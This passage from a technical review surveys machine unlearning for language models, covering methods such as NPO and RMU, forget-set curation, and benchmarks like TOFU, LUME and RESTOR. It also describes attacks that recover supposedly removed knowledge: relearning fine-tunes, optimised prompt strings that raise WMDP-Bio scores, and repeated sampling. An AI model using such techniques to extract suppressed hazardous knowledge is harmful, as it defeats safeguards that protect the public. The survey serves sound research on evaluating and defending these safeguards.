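L_GD = L_GA − α × log π(y | x), with the second term averaged over the retain set.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts DPO by keeping only the worse answer of each pair, which here is the one the model should forget. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, the objective is

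L_NPO = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β), averaged over the forget set,

where β is a setting. This quantity cannot fall below zero. Compared with gradient ascent, NPO pushes down on an answer with a strength of 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the strength is also 1. With β = 1, the strength drops to about 0.02 once the answer is 100 times less probable, so the method largely leaves suppressed answers alone. SimNPO, a simpler variant, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer instead.

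Representation misdirection (RMU), which the developers of WMDP introduced, works on the activations h(x) at one chosen layer of the model:

L_RMU = ‖h(x) − c·u‖² averaged over the forget set + α‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² averaged over the retain set.

Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and h₀ gives the original model's activations. The first term makes the model's activations on the unwanted text meaningless, and the second keeps its activations on other text close to the original model's. RMU doesn't target particular answers, so it is suited to removing knowledge of whole subjects, such as biological threats.

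### Frequent facts and rare ones

Krishnan and colleagues compared frequent facts with rare ones using three unlearning methods: gradient ascent, SimNPO and training the model to answer "I don't know". They applied these methods to OLMo-7B and to their own small models trained on invented biographies. All three methods included ordinary training on a retain set, so what they call "gradient ascent" is what others call gradient difference.

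In the small models, the researchers unlearned answers to questions such as which company a person worked for. They then tested the same fact in two ways, by asking the question and by having the model complete a sentence from the person's biography. In the 20-million-parameter model, scores on the questions fell below 20%, both for people whose biographies had appeared often in training and for people whose biographies had appeared a tenth as often. But the model could still complete the biographies, and it scored about 20 points higher on the more frequent ones. A developer who tested only the questions would have concluded that unlearning had worked equally well for both groups. Training the model to say "I don't know" had almost no effect on its ability to complete the biographies, where scores stayed above 98%.

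The OLMo-7B experiments add ZSRE, a set of Wikipedia questions on many subjects, to the country-capital and book-author pairs. The table shows how often the median pair in each group occurs in Dolma.

| Pairs | Low-count group | Medium-count group | High-count group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and capitals | 4,897 | 202,202 | 1,749,344 |
| ZSRE questions | 226 | 1,940 | 185,913 |
| Books and authors | 124 | 7,436 | 21,362 |

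They unlearned either the low-count or the high-count group, with the medium-count group as the retain set in both cases. For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot the low-count pairs more thoroughly on every test and with every set of questions. It often still answered reworded questions about the high-count pairs. Even when it stopped answering them, its score on a true-or-false test of the same facts stayed above 99% of its starting value.

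The count groups are relative to each set of questions. A typical low-count capital occurs about 40 times as often as a typical low-count book, and more often than a medium-count ZSRE pair. The experiment therefore shows that frequency matters within each set, but it does not establish a number of exposures above which unlearning fails.

### One pair from start to finish

For example, the names "China" and "Beijing" occur within 200 tokens of each other about 28 million times in Dolma, more often than any other country and its capital, so they are in the high-count group. The forget example is the question "What is the capital of China?" with the answer "Beijing", formatted as a conversation because Krishnan and colleagues used a chat-tuned version of OLMo-7B.

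The unlearning objective applies only to the word "Beijing". The model continues to train normally on the question, since it should still be able to process ordinary English. Krishnan and colleagues found that this made unlearning more stable. The model also trains on medium-count pairs, such as Slovakia and Bratislava, so that it keeps its general ability to name capitals. Each experiment used three seeds.

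Afterwards they asked for the capital of China in different words and measured how closely the answer matched "Beijing". For the true-or-false test, they gave the model ten sample questions with answers already marked true or false, followed by the question about China with the answer "Beijing", and compared the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False". They reported results only for whole groups, so the outcome for this pair is unknown, but the results suggest that the model would still mark "Beijing" as correct even if it no longer produced that answer itself.

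### Why the tests disagree

Recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, and unlearning had trained the model only against producing the answer after a question. The true-or-false test puts the answer in the prompt, so it can detect knowledge that the model no longer shows when asked the question. But it asks only about correct answers, so a model that tended to say "True" would score well. That tendency cannot explain why low-count pairs scored lower on the same test. A relearning test, which briefly fine-tunes the model to see whether the knowledge returns, does not depend on the form of the question.

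Measurements of side effects disagreed too. Unlearning made OLMo-7B much worse at answering unrelated questions in its own words, but left its scores on short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag unchanged. Krishnan and colleagues could not use MMLU to choose their training settings because it did not track the damage. Researchers who measure side effects only with MMLU may therefore miss a loss of ability.

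According to the paper's summary, the mismatch between probability-based and generation-based tests gets worse as models grow. The evidence for this trend comes only from small models trained on invented biographies. As their size increased, unlearning suppressed the answers to questions more completely but left more of the biographies intact. Both of these tests score generated text, so they don't measure the mismatch with probabilities. That mismatch appeared in OLMo-7B, which was tested at a single size. Together, the results suggest that unlearning hides knowledge in larger models more than it removes it, but nobody has measured the OLMo gap across several sizes.

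### What a count of nearby names misses

Krishnan and colleagues counted some passages that never state the fact, and they sometimes searched for the wrong names. They counted Othello under its full title, "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice", which occurs near Shakespeare's name only 128 times. That puts one of the best-known plays in English in the low-count group, along with a young-adult novel with 112 occurrences. The count for Ukraine and Kyiv misses every passage with the older spelling Kiev. Ireland and Dublin occur together more often than France and Paris, perhaps because "Dublin, Ireland" is common in addresses. One ZSRE question asks which studio produced the film *Easy A* but gives its director, Will Gluck, as the answer.

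If such errors are random, they blur the differences between the groups and make the effect of frequency look smaller than it is. Fame makes the effect look larger, because a model can often infer a famous fact. For example, it could infer that Beijing is China's capital from news reports that never state it.

Even an exact count would not fully describe exposure, because memorisation also depends on the size of the corpus and when the text appears in training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted passages, invented biographies and test questions in the pretraining text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, choosing at random which texts to repeat and how often. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised the texts less well when the corpus had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion. Counts from different corpora are therefore hard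 to compare. Models that saw the planted texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end, while those that saw them only in the last quarter memorised more than usual.

### Finding everything the model saw

Krishnan and colleagues wrote their own forget examples. In practice, someone may ask a developer to stop a model from reproducing a song without knowing which documents the model learned the lyrics from. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied how to turn such a request into a forget set. Their benchmark, CLEANSLATE, covers 4,616 songs from the American charts and 50 books. It counts a passage as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, has at least a 0.1% chance of writing the next 100 exactly.

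To see how widely songs and books had spread, they searched three corpora: Olmo 3's midtraining text, about 11% of its pretraining mix (five subject areas, including literature and entertainment), and a web crawl of about 9 trillion tokens. In the midtraining text alone, matches of at least five words covered 94% of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and came from at least 147 documents. Across the three corpora, sources quoting the song included a computer program, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a sandwich review. A search for lyrics pages would miss most of these sources.

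A corpus can also contain passages from a work published after the corpus was collected. A song by The Weeknd came out after Olmo 3's data had been collected, but about a fifth of its lyrics appeared in that data in runs of at least seven words, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

Jha and colleagues compared three ways of building a forget set, which they call curators:

- BM25, a standard search method, ranks passages by the words they share with the requested work and gives more weight to rare words. They ran it on the midtraining text and on the pretraining sample.
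- An exact-text search, a compact version of infini-gram, finds the longest passages that the midtraining text shares with the work.
- The evaluation-aware curator skips the search and uses every passage from the requested work that the test will score. It isn't a practical method, but it shows what happens when a forget set contains exactly the right text.

They asked each model to forget up to 50 works. The table gives the percentage fall in extractable passages, averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. A large fall is good for "Requested", which covers the works the models should stop reproducing, but is damage for "Other", which covers all other works. UNDIAL, the third unlearning method alongside SimNPO and RMU, trains the model to imitate a copy of itself whose score for the correct next token has been lowered.

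| Source of the forget set | SimNPO: requested | SimNPO: other | UNDIAL: requested | UNDIAL: other | RMU: requested | RMU: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining sample | 10.5 | 18.7 | 98.2 | 83.5 | 32.8 | 35.5 |
| BM25, midtraining text | 6.8 | 20.1 | 92.9 | 86.5 | 37.4 | 48.2 |
| Exact search, midtraining text | 7.9 | 20.6 | 84.5 | 79.0 | 34.8 | 44.3 |
| Evaluation-aware | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 84.1 | 67.5 | 66.1 |

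With SimNPO, the effect ranged from almost none to complete suppression, depending on the forget set. With UNDIAL, every forget set suppressed the requested songs and books, but the models also stopped reproducing most of the others. No combination of method and forget set selectively suppressed the requested works. With the evaluation-aware forget sets, average scores on six tests of general ability fell by 5.1 points after SimNPO and hardly changed after UNDIAL.

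Two design choices make the comparison harder to interpret. The forget sets differed in size but the number of passes through each was fixed, so larger sets also meant more training steps. This may account for some of the evaluation-aware curator's effect. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, with nothing to teach the models to keep reproducing other songs, which probably contributed to the damage.

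The experiment is also weak evidence on whether searching a model's own training data helps. Jha and colleagues tested six models with SimNPO, and only the two Olmo 3 models had trained on the corpora that the researchers searched. For Olmo 3 32B, the search-based forget sets cut extraction of the requested works by 43% to 45% and of other works by 31% to 36%. It was the only model for which extraction consistently fell more for the requested works than for other works. But extraction of the requested works fell by a similar amount (39% to 48%) for Gemma 3 12B, which Google trained on different data, and barely changed for Olmo 3 7B. Model size seems to have mattered more than whether the search covered the model's own training data.

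Suppressing a song also differs from the formal goal of unlearning. Models can sometimes complete text they have never seen, especially if it repeats. The Weeknd's "Drive" came out after Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 were trained, yet both gave high probabilities to parts of its chorus. So a model retrained without any copy of a song might still produce some of its lines.

Another way to build a forget set is to work back from the unwanted answer. In *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the correction to the weights that an unwanted answer would cause with the correction from each training example. They put examples with similar corrections in the forget set and those with opposite corrections in the retain set. In one test on OLMo 2 7B, this preserved more of the model's other behaviour than a forget set taken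 from the correct labels, but removed slightly less of the unwanted behaviour. Their search took 42 seconds per query after compression and covered 52,000 fine-tuning examples, whereas a pretraining corpus has billions of documents.

### Why benchmarks add new material

Ramakrishna and colleagues avoided the search problem by teaching OLMo new text and then testing whether unlearning methods could remove it. They explain that an earlier benchmark used the Harry Potter books as its forget set, but similar material also appears on Wikipedia and social media. A model could unlearn the books and still know the story from those sources.

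LUME has three collections of short documents. The first contains 393 stories written by the language model Mixtral, with randomly generated names and places. The second contains 405 biographies of invented people, with birthdays, phone numbers and Social Security numbers from a range that the US government never assigns. The third contains 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. Ramakrishna and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on all three until the models could reproduce the documents, then put about half of each collection in the forget set and the rest in the retain set.

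This design guarantees that the forget set is complete for the invented material. Training a reference model also takes little compute, because a researcher can fine-tune the original OLMo on the retain set alone instead of repeating pretraining.

The methods did poorly even under these favourable conditions. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and a variant of gradient ascent that keeps the model's predictions close to the original's all drove scores on the forget set to zero over ten passes through the data, but scores on the retain set collapsed too. With gradient difference, the model later recovered some of the retained material, probably by memorising it again. NPO did less damage, though its scores also fell towards zero. All four methods lowered MMLU scores considerably, and gradient ascent lowered them most. Krishnan and colleagues saw no such fall, probably because they tuned the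 settings for each set of questions, whereas Ramakrishna and colleagues used the same settings for every method.

Ramakrishna and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, which uses the model's loss on a document to predict whether the model had trained on it. A perfect attack scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. The attack stayed well above 50% after NPO, so traces of the documents remained. After gradient difference it fell below 50%, because the model had become worse at predicting the forgotten biographies than ones it had never seen. This is also a failure, since a model trained without the forgotten biographies would predict both equally well.

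### Checking that a target was absent

The design works only if the model had not already learned the target material in pretraining. With an open-weight model, a researcher can ask about the material before fine-tuning, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model never saw it. With a fully open model, the researcher can also search the pretraining corpus for its names and sentences. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for using OLMo 2 and Pythia, though they do not describe a search. Their targets, answers about an invented world and science-fiction replies to a trigger word, are at least unlikely to occur in a public corpus.

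Wei and colleagues searched the corpus for every text they planned to plant and deleted the 7,540 documents that contained one, less than 0.002% of the corpus. Short texts match many unrelated documents by accident, so when a short text had matches, they discarded the text rather than the documents. As a second safeguard, they chose some of the texts from material written after the corpus had been collected.

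A search that finds no match in the training data cannot rule out a paraphrase, and a story with invented names may follow a plot that the model has read many times. LUME's real biographies raise a different problem, because they came from Dolma, which OLMo had already trained on. For these biographies, the forget set covers only the copies that the researchers added, so the model may still know the facts from pretraining even after it perfectly unlearns that set.

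### What fine-tuned benchmarks leave out

Material added by fine-tuning is learned recently, from a few wordings, and is mostly unconnected to anything else the model learned. Facts from pretraining are spread over many documents and support each other. Fine-tuning also gives every document about the same number of exposures, so LUME cannot test the effect that Krishnan and colleagues found. LUME also supplies the whole forget set, and Jha and colleagues found that obtaining the whole set is the hard part. Success on such a benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that a method can remove virology, which a model learns from thousands of papers and textbooks.

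The Hubble models come closer to the conditions of pretraining. Wei and colleagues planted each text between 0 and 256 times among ordinary documents, and they offer the invented biographies as a test for unlearning. Because the people are invented, fame cannot explain a difference between those who appear often and those who appear rarely, as is also true of Krishnan and colleagues' small models. The biographies that were never planted show how the model treats people it has never read about.

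However, the planted copies are usually identical, unlike real mentions of a fact. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded copies, and at high repetition it was easier to extract facts from the 8-billion-parameter version using only a person's name. Unlearning a single wording may therefore be easier than unlearning the fact. The range of exposures is also limited, since no biography appears more than 256 times, whereas the median country-capital pair in Krishnan and colleagues' low-count group appears almost 5,000 times.

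## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is removed or only suppressed

A model that fails questions about its forget set after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, but it may also be withholding it, failing only on that kind of question, or performing worse at everything. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, after NPO had targeted the biology part of WMDP. It answered 26% of the questions correctly, about the rate for guessing among four options. Given a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose that more than 90% of the time. Allowed to answer in its own words, it wrote gibberish. A model that had never read about viruses would still write English, so the 26% reflects damage rather than clean removal.

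A low score can also depend on the wording of the questions. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that unlearning something in one language does not necessarily remove it in others. More drastic methods can break the model, as NPO did here. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that methods tend either to leave knowledge that returns when a prompt emphasises the right keywords, or to remove much more than the target.

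### Comparison with a reference model

The most direct test is to compare the unlearned model with a reference model trained without the target text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls training such a model from scratch infeasible at modern sizes. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, avoids training from scratch by adding the target text through fine-tuning, as LUME does. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and a reference copy on only the authors the model should still remember after unlearning.

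Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, did this with OLMo 2 7B and tried to make it forget a tenth of the authors. For each question, GPT-4o compared the unlearned model's answer with the correct answer, the reference model's answer and several wrong ones, and picked the closest. An answer counted as forgotten if GPT-4o did not pick the correct answer, and as a match if it picked the reference model's. For authors the model should remember, an answer counted as retained if GPT-4o picked either the correct answer or the reference model's. The table gives percentages.

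| Model | Forgotten | Matches reference | Other authors retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19 | 14 | 94 |
| Reference | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 45 | 23 | 83 |
| NPO | 71 | 30 | 76 |
| RMU | 92 | 8 | 94 |

RMU looks best on forgetting and on retention, but its answers almost never resemble the reference model's because it often refuses to answer questions about the forgotten authors. Rezaei and colleagues point out that a refusal can reveal that someone asked for an author's removal. That is a serious fault if the aim is privacy, but much less serious if the aim is to keep a model from explaining how to culture a virus.

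The reference model also shows that a score of zero is often the wrong target. It scored 0.37 on word overlap with the correct answers without training on text about these authors, partly because its wrong answers copy the phrasing of the question. RMU scored 0.14, which is further from the reference even though it looks like more thorough forgetting.

### Membership inference

Membership inference, which Ramakrishna and colleagues used on LUME, can show that a model was trained on a text it no longer reproduces. The min-k% attack averages the log-probabilities of the least probable k per cent of tokens in a document and uses the result to separate forgotten documents from unseen ones. It uses these tokens because a model trained on a document gives even its most unusual words a fairly high probability. A score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing.

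Rezaei and colleagues ran this attack on MUSE-Books, a benchmark in which a model trains on 29 books and must then forget four of them. Before unlearning, the attack scored 1.00 on OLMo 2 7B, compared with 0.45 on the reference model. After NPO, the attack still scored 1.00, even though the model's continuations of passages from the four books overlapped with the originals no more than the reference model's did. More of their individual tokens did match exactly (64% against 54%). After gradient difference, the attack scored 0.50, close to the reference, but the model had also lost much of its knowledge of the 25 books it should have kept (its score on them fell from 0.62 to 0.45).

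Membership inference can also mislead when unlearning has badly damaged a model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, an open-weight model, for 100 consecutive removal requests. Accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to zero, and the attack's score fell from 70.8% to 26.1%. When they trained the model on the forgotten text again, accuracy rose only to 2.1%, but the attack's score rose to 74.5%, as if the model had recovered the text. Xu and colleagues explain that the probabilities of the forgotten text recover faster than those of other text, and the attack measures only the gap between the two.

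### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks record only the model's most probable answer. Deployed models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so they can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives the forgotten answer with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1% and 128 attempts, that is 72%.

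Reisizadeh and colleagues turned this into a measure. They score every answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten information it contains, and define

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. To estimate it, they generate n = 200 answers to each question. When the score is simply yes or no and c of the answers leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

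where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k answers contains no leak. The table shows results on TOFU for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, as percentages. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and RULE is the researchers' own method, which repeatedly samples the model's answers during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set.

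| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 88.6 |
| Reference | 16.9 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 55.2 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make a model forget. The reference model's score weakens this conclusion, because that model never trained on these authors and still appears to leak 62% of the answers in 128 attempts. NPO's score of 74.5% is about 12 points higher than the reference, and BLUR-NPO leaks less than the reference. The reference model must be guessing many of the answers. In another of their tests, a reference model was asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and one of its 64 answers was 669, which is correct.

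RULE is very effective at stopping the model from giving the answers. But it is far below the reference, so it does not meet the formal definition of unlearning, and someone who sampled the model often enough could probably tell which authors RULE had suppressed.

These figures come from sampling that can choose any token. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted the model to its most probable tokens, leakage on TOFU barely rose with the number of attempts. A company that serves a model through its own interface can impose this limit, but people who download the weights can sample without it.

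### Relearning from other facts

Fine-tuning is a stronger probe than prompting because it changes the weights. The simplest relearning test fine-tunes the model on the forget set itself. But this training may teach the facts again, and without a baseline, the speed of relearning doesn't show whether the model had kept them. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, collect facts that cannot be inferred from one another and split them at random into two groups, T and V. They unlearn both groups, fine-tune the model on T alone, and test it on V. Knowing the year of one historical event, for example, does not reveal the year of another, so if the score on V recovers, the model must have kept that information.

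They define removal in terms of mutual information. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

If unlearning removes the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the resulting weights should not differ predictably from those it would have produced if the training text had given the year as 1949. Deeb and Roger consider membership inference less useful for preventing misuse because it detects whether a document was in the corpus, whereas a misuser cares whether the model can still supply the fact.

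They tested Llama 3 8B on dates of twentieth-century events, on MMLU questions, on a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed, and on invented birthdays that they had first taught the model by fine-tuning. In each run they relearned 628 facts and tested 157 others. They unlearned the facts as plain text but used multiple-choice questions for relearning and testing, so that a method could not succeed merely by breaking one format. They then calculated

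recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after relearning / accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% after unlearning with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, as long as the model had kept most of its other knowledge. The tests with invented birthdays suggested that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to unlearn robustly, which is another reason for caution about results on TOFU and LUME.

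The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 64% on a four-option test, a model that knows nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 39%. Even so, a rate of 88% is much closer to full recovery than to 39%.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) offers a different explanation for the recovery. Unlearning hazardous facts probably disrupts harmless concepts in the same field, and retraining on related text may repair those concepts. If so, the model had lost access to the facts rather than hidden them. The facts would still have been in the weights, so the risk of misuse would remain.

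More recent methods do better on the same test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.1 8B, which originally scored 57.6% on the computer security part of WMDP. RMU cut the score to 28.7%, but relearning brought it back to 54.6%. With the combination of methods that best resisted relearning, which included CIR, the score was 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after relearning, and the model's MMLU score fell by less than half a point.

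Xiao and colleagues think most methods are fragile because they mainly shift a model's activations along the few directions that vary most across texts, and further training easily shifts them back. Their method excludes those directions, so it has to change activations along the others. But Rosati and colleagues showed with the filtered biology models that slow relearning does not prove that knowledge is absent. An attack designed for the new method might still recover the knowledge, and the main results include no reference model for interpreting the 31.6%.

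### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

The recovery of V could hide damage elsewhere in the model, so Xu and colleagues also tracked the text that the model should have kept. They classify results by whether the model lost its other abilities and whether relearning restored the forgotten ones. The table gives percentage accuracy for Yi-6B, which went through the same 100 removal requests at each of two training step sizes, then one round of training on the forgotten text.

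| Unlearning with gradient ascent | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Steps six times larger | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. Both versions look badly damaged from their scores after unlearning, but the first had lost almost nothing permanently. Xu and colleagues retrained the model on the forget set alone, so the forget set score's return to 80% could be fresh learning. The retain set's recovery is stronger evidence that the knowledge remained, because the retraining did not include that set.

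The difference was also visible in the activations before any relearning. On the forget set, the average distance between the original and unlearned models' activations was about 12 with small steps and 133 with large ones. A developer could use this distance to predict recovery, at least for the same model and relearning procedure.

Xu and colleagues looked for permanent forgetting without other damage, but never found it in their main experiments, where training on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. They came closest with WAGLE, which updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after training on part of the retain set. But this relearning did not use the forgotten text, and accuracy on the retain set was still seven points below the original. They describe the result as only "seemingly"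 irreversible.

### Are these tests conclusive?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many tests add information to the model they are testing. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about those authors, but its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess. An unlearned model could therefore recover its score on such a benchmark without having kept any of the forgotten facts.

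They make a similar argument about prompts. An earlier study had optimised a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a string of that length can carry up to

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

Encoding the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the string might simply contain the answers, but their evidence shows only that it has enough room for them. The earlier researchers had optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, so they had no way to encode the answers to the other questions.

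Their experiment is more persuasive. They overfitted a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio questions, then used that model and seven of the questions to optimise a string. Adding the string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have given the model facts, but a simpler explanation is that it encouraged the kind of test-taking shortcuts that O'Brien and colleagues found in WMDP-Bio. Either way, the original model had not unlearned anything, so a similar rise in an unlearned model is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

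The format of the relearning examples also affects the result. Feng and colleagues unlearned WMDP-Bio from one model using multiple-choice questions and from another using full documents, then relearned each in both formats. The models generally recovered the knowledge from fewer examples when the formats matched. An evaluator who picks the wrong format could wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone, so tests can overstate the success of unlearning as well as understate it. Feng and colleagues recommend that tests add as little information as possible and cover the ways people will use the model, including asking it for answers in its own words.

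Their criticism does not undermine every relearning result. They cite an experiment in which RMU cut a model's WMDP-Bio accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five examples could not have taught the model that much biology, and the critics regard the recovery as a sign of weak unlearning. Deeb and Roger also anticipated part of the problem by requiring that learning T should not improve scores on V in a model that had seen neither, and they checked this for their invented birthdays. Running the same fine-tuning on a reference model would answer most of the remaining doubts, because whatever the training teaches would raise the reference model's score too.

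### An invented example

All the numbers here are invented. A developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. The model scores 60% on 200 four-option questions about it. A reference model, trained the same way but without data on the subject, scores 32%, a little above guessing because some answers are easy to infer. The developer tries three unlearning methods. Every model is then fine-tuned on the same set of other questions about the subject and retested. The last column gives accuracy on a general knowledge test before relearning.

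| Model | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | – | 62 | 55 |
| Reference | 32 | – | 38 | 54 |
| Method A | 60 | 33 | 39 | 54 |
| Method B | 60 | 26 | 58 | 54 |
| Method C | 60 | 25 | 27 | 38 |

Methods B and C look best after unlearning, but only A shows the pattern expected from removal. A's model scores higher than the other two at that point, but it stays close to the reference model throughout. B's model regains almost everything, which suggests suppression. C's model does not recover, but it has lost 17 points of general knowledge and gains less from fine-tuning than a model that was never trained on the subject, which suggests damage.

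One way to express the difference is to calculate how much of the original model's advantage over the reference comes back, using scores after relearning:

(unlearned − reference) / (original − reference).

This gives 4% for A, 83% for B and −46% for C. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would be 63% for A, but the reference model would score 61% on the same measure, so A's high rate would not indicate substantial recovery.

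Even A's model could still hold slightly more knowledge of the subject than the reference model does, because with 200 questions, chance alone produces differences of about five points between two models with equal knowledge. A's method may also have made the weights slow to fine-tune without removing the knowledge. That explanation would be less likely if the result held when the attack was repeated with other learning rates and other text.

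### Restoring what a model knew before

Removing the influence of false documents should also restore the correct knowledge they displaced. *RESTOR* (2024) tests this with 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, of which Llama 3 8B knew about 66%. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues trained the model further on 3,000 GPT-4-written passages containing false versions of these facts, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Each false fact appeared about 60 times. The model from before this training served as the reference, so they did not need to train another.

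The false passages lowered accuracy more when they also contained true facts about unrelated subjects. Accuracy fell to 61% with no such facts and to 44% with five per passage. Gradient ascent then lowered it further, to 38%, while NPO raised it to 64%, nearly the original level. In a version with four unrelated facts per passage, Rezaei and colleagues examined the questions that the reference model had answered correctly and the corrupted model had not. NPO restored the right answer for 73% of these questions. Gradient ascent restored it for 21% and replaced the false answer with a different wrong one for 66%, so a test that checked only for the false answer would have counted most of these questions as successes.

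NPO used only the false passages and no correct facts about the 50 people, so it could restore the right answers only if they were still in the weights. This means training on the false passages had suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it. The design probably made recovery easier, because both the corruption and the unlearning changed the model through the same kind of small added weights. In a harder version, the researchers replaced the names in ordinary Wikipedia passages with those of five of the famous people. Accuracy on those five fell from 67% to 31%, and no method improved it by more than two points.

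### Using checkpoints from before the exposure

Unlearning methods usually start from the finished model and have to estimate what the forget set did to it. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei and colleagues instead use a checkpoint saved before the model met the forget set. They fine-tune this checkpoint, with weights θ₀, on the forget set to obtain weights θ₁. The difference between the two estimates the effect of the forget set, and they subtract it from the finished model θ:

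θ(unlearned) = θ − α(θ₁ − θ₀),

where α sets the strength. They can also add a similar difference for a retain set. The earlier checkpoint could not simply replace the finished model, because it lacks everything the model learned afterwards.

OLMo 2 7B was suitable for this because Ai2 had released its checkpoints. The researchers corrupted the model with the RESTOR passages, which lowered its accuracy from 49.8% to 37.6%. Their method raised it to 47.8% using the checkpoint from just before the corruption, and to 45.7% using one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier. The best of the other methods reached 40.3%. NPO lowered accuracy slightly further, to 34.7%, although it had restored Llama 3 almost completely in the earlier paper. The two papers used different models and possibly different NPO settings, so a method's success in one study is weak evidence that it will work in another.

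On TOFU, 42% of the method's answers matched the reference model's with the latest checkpoint, compared with 30% for NPO. With the earliest checkpoint, the share fell to 31% and the model lost knowledge of many authors it should have retained. On MUSE-Books, the membership inference attack scored 0.37 with the latest checkpoint, fairly close to the reference model's 0.45, but 0.04 with one intermediate checkpoint. A score far below the reference model's is also a failure, as with gradient difference on LUME, although Rezaei and colleagues count any score below the reference model's as complete success.

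In all these experiments, the target text entered after pretraining, so the researchers could repeat them on Llama using only the base and instruction-tuned versions that Meta releases. Removing a document from the middle of pretraining would require a checkpoint from before the document first appeared. Outsiders can identify that checkpoint only if the developer has published both the checkpoints and the order of the training text. Even then, if the text recurs throughout the corpus, like the song lyrics that Jha and colleagues searched for, there may be no useful checkpoint from before its first appearance.

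The other tests need less access. Researchers can sample repeatedly from an open-weight model or fine-tune it on new facts, and if the target is invented text, they can make a reference model by fine-tuning. Open data matters when the target comes from pretraining, because researchers must then establish what the model saw and what a model without that exposure would be like.

### Filtered models as references

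Models trained on filtered data can provide this missing reference. Researchers can use unlearning to try to remove knowledge of biological threats from the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, then compare it with a filtered model under the same prompts, fine-tuning and tests. On the robust WMDP-Bio questions, the filtered models scored 34% to 37%, so an unlearned model that scored 25% would have forgotten too much or lost other abilities.

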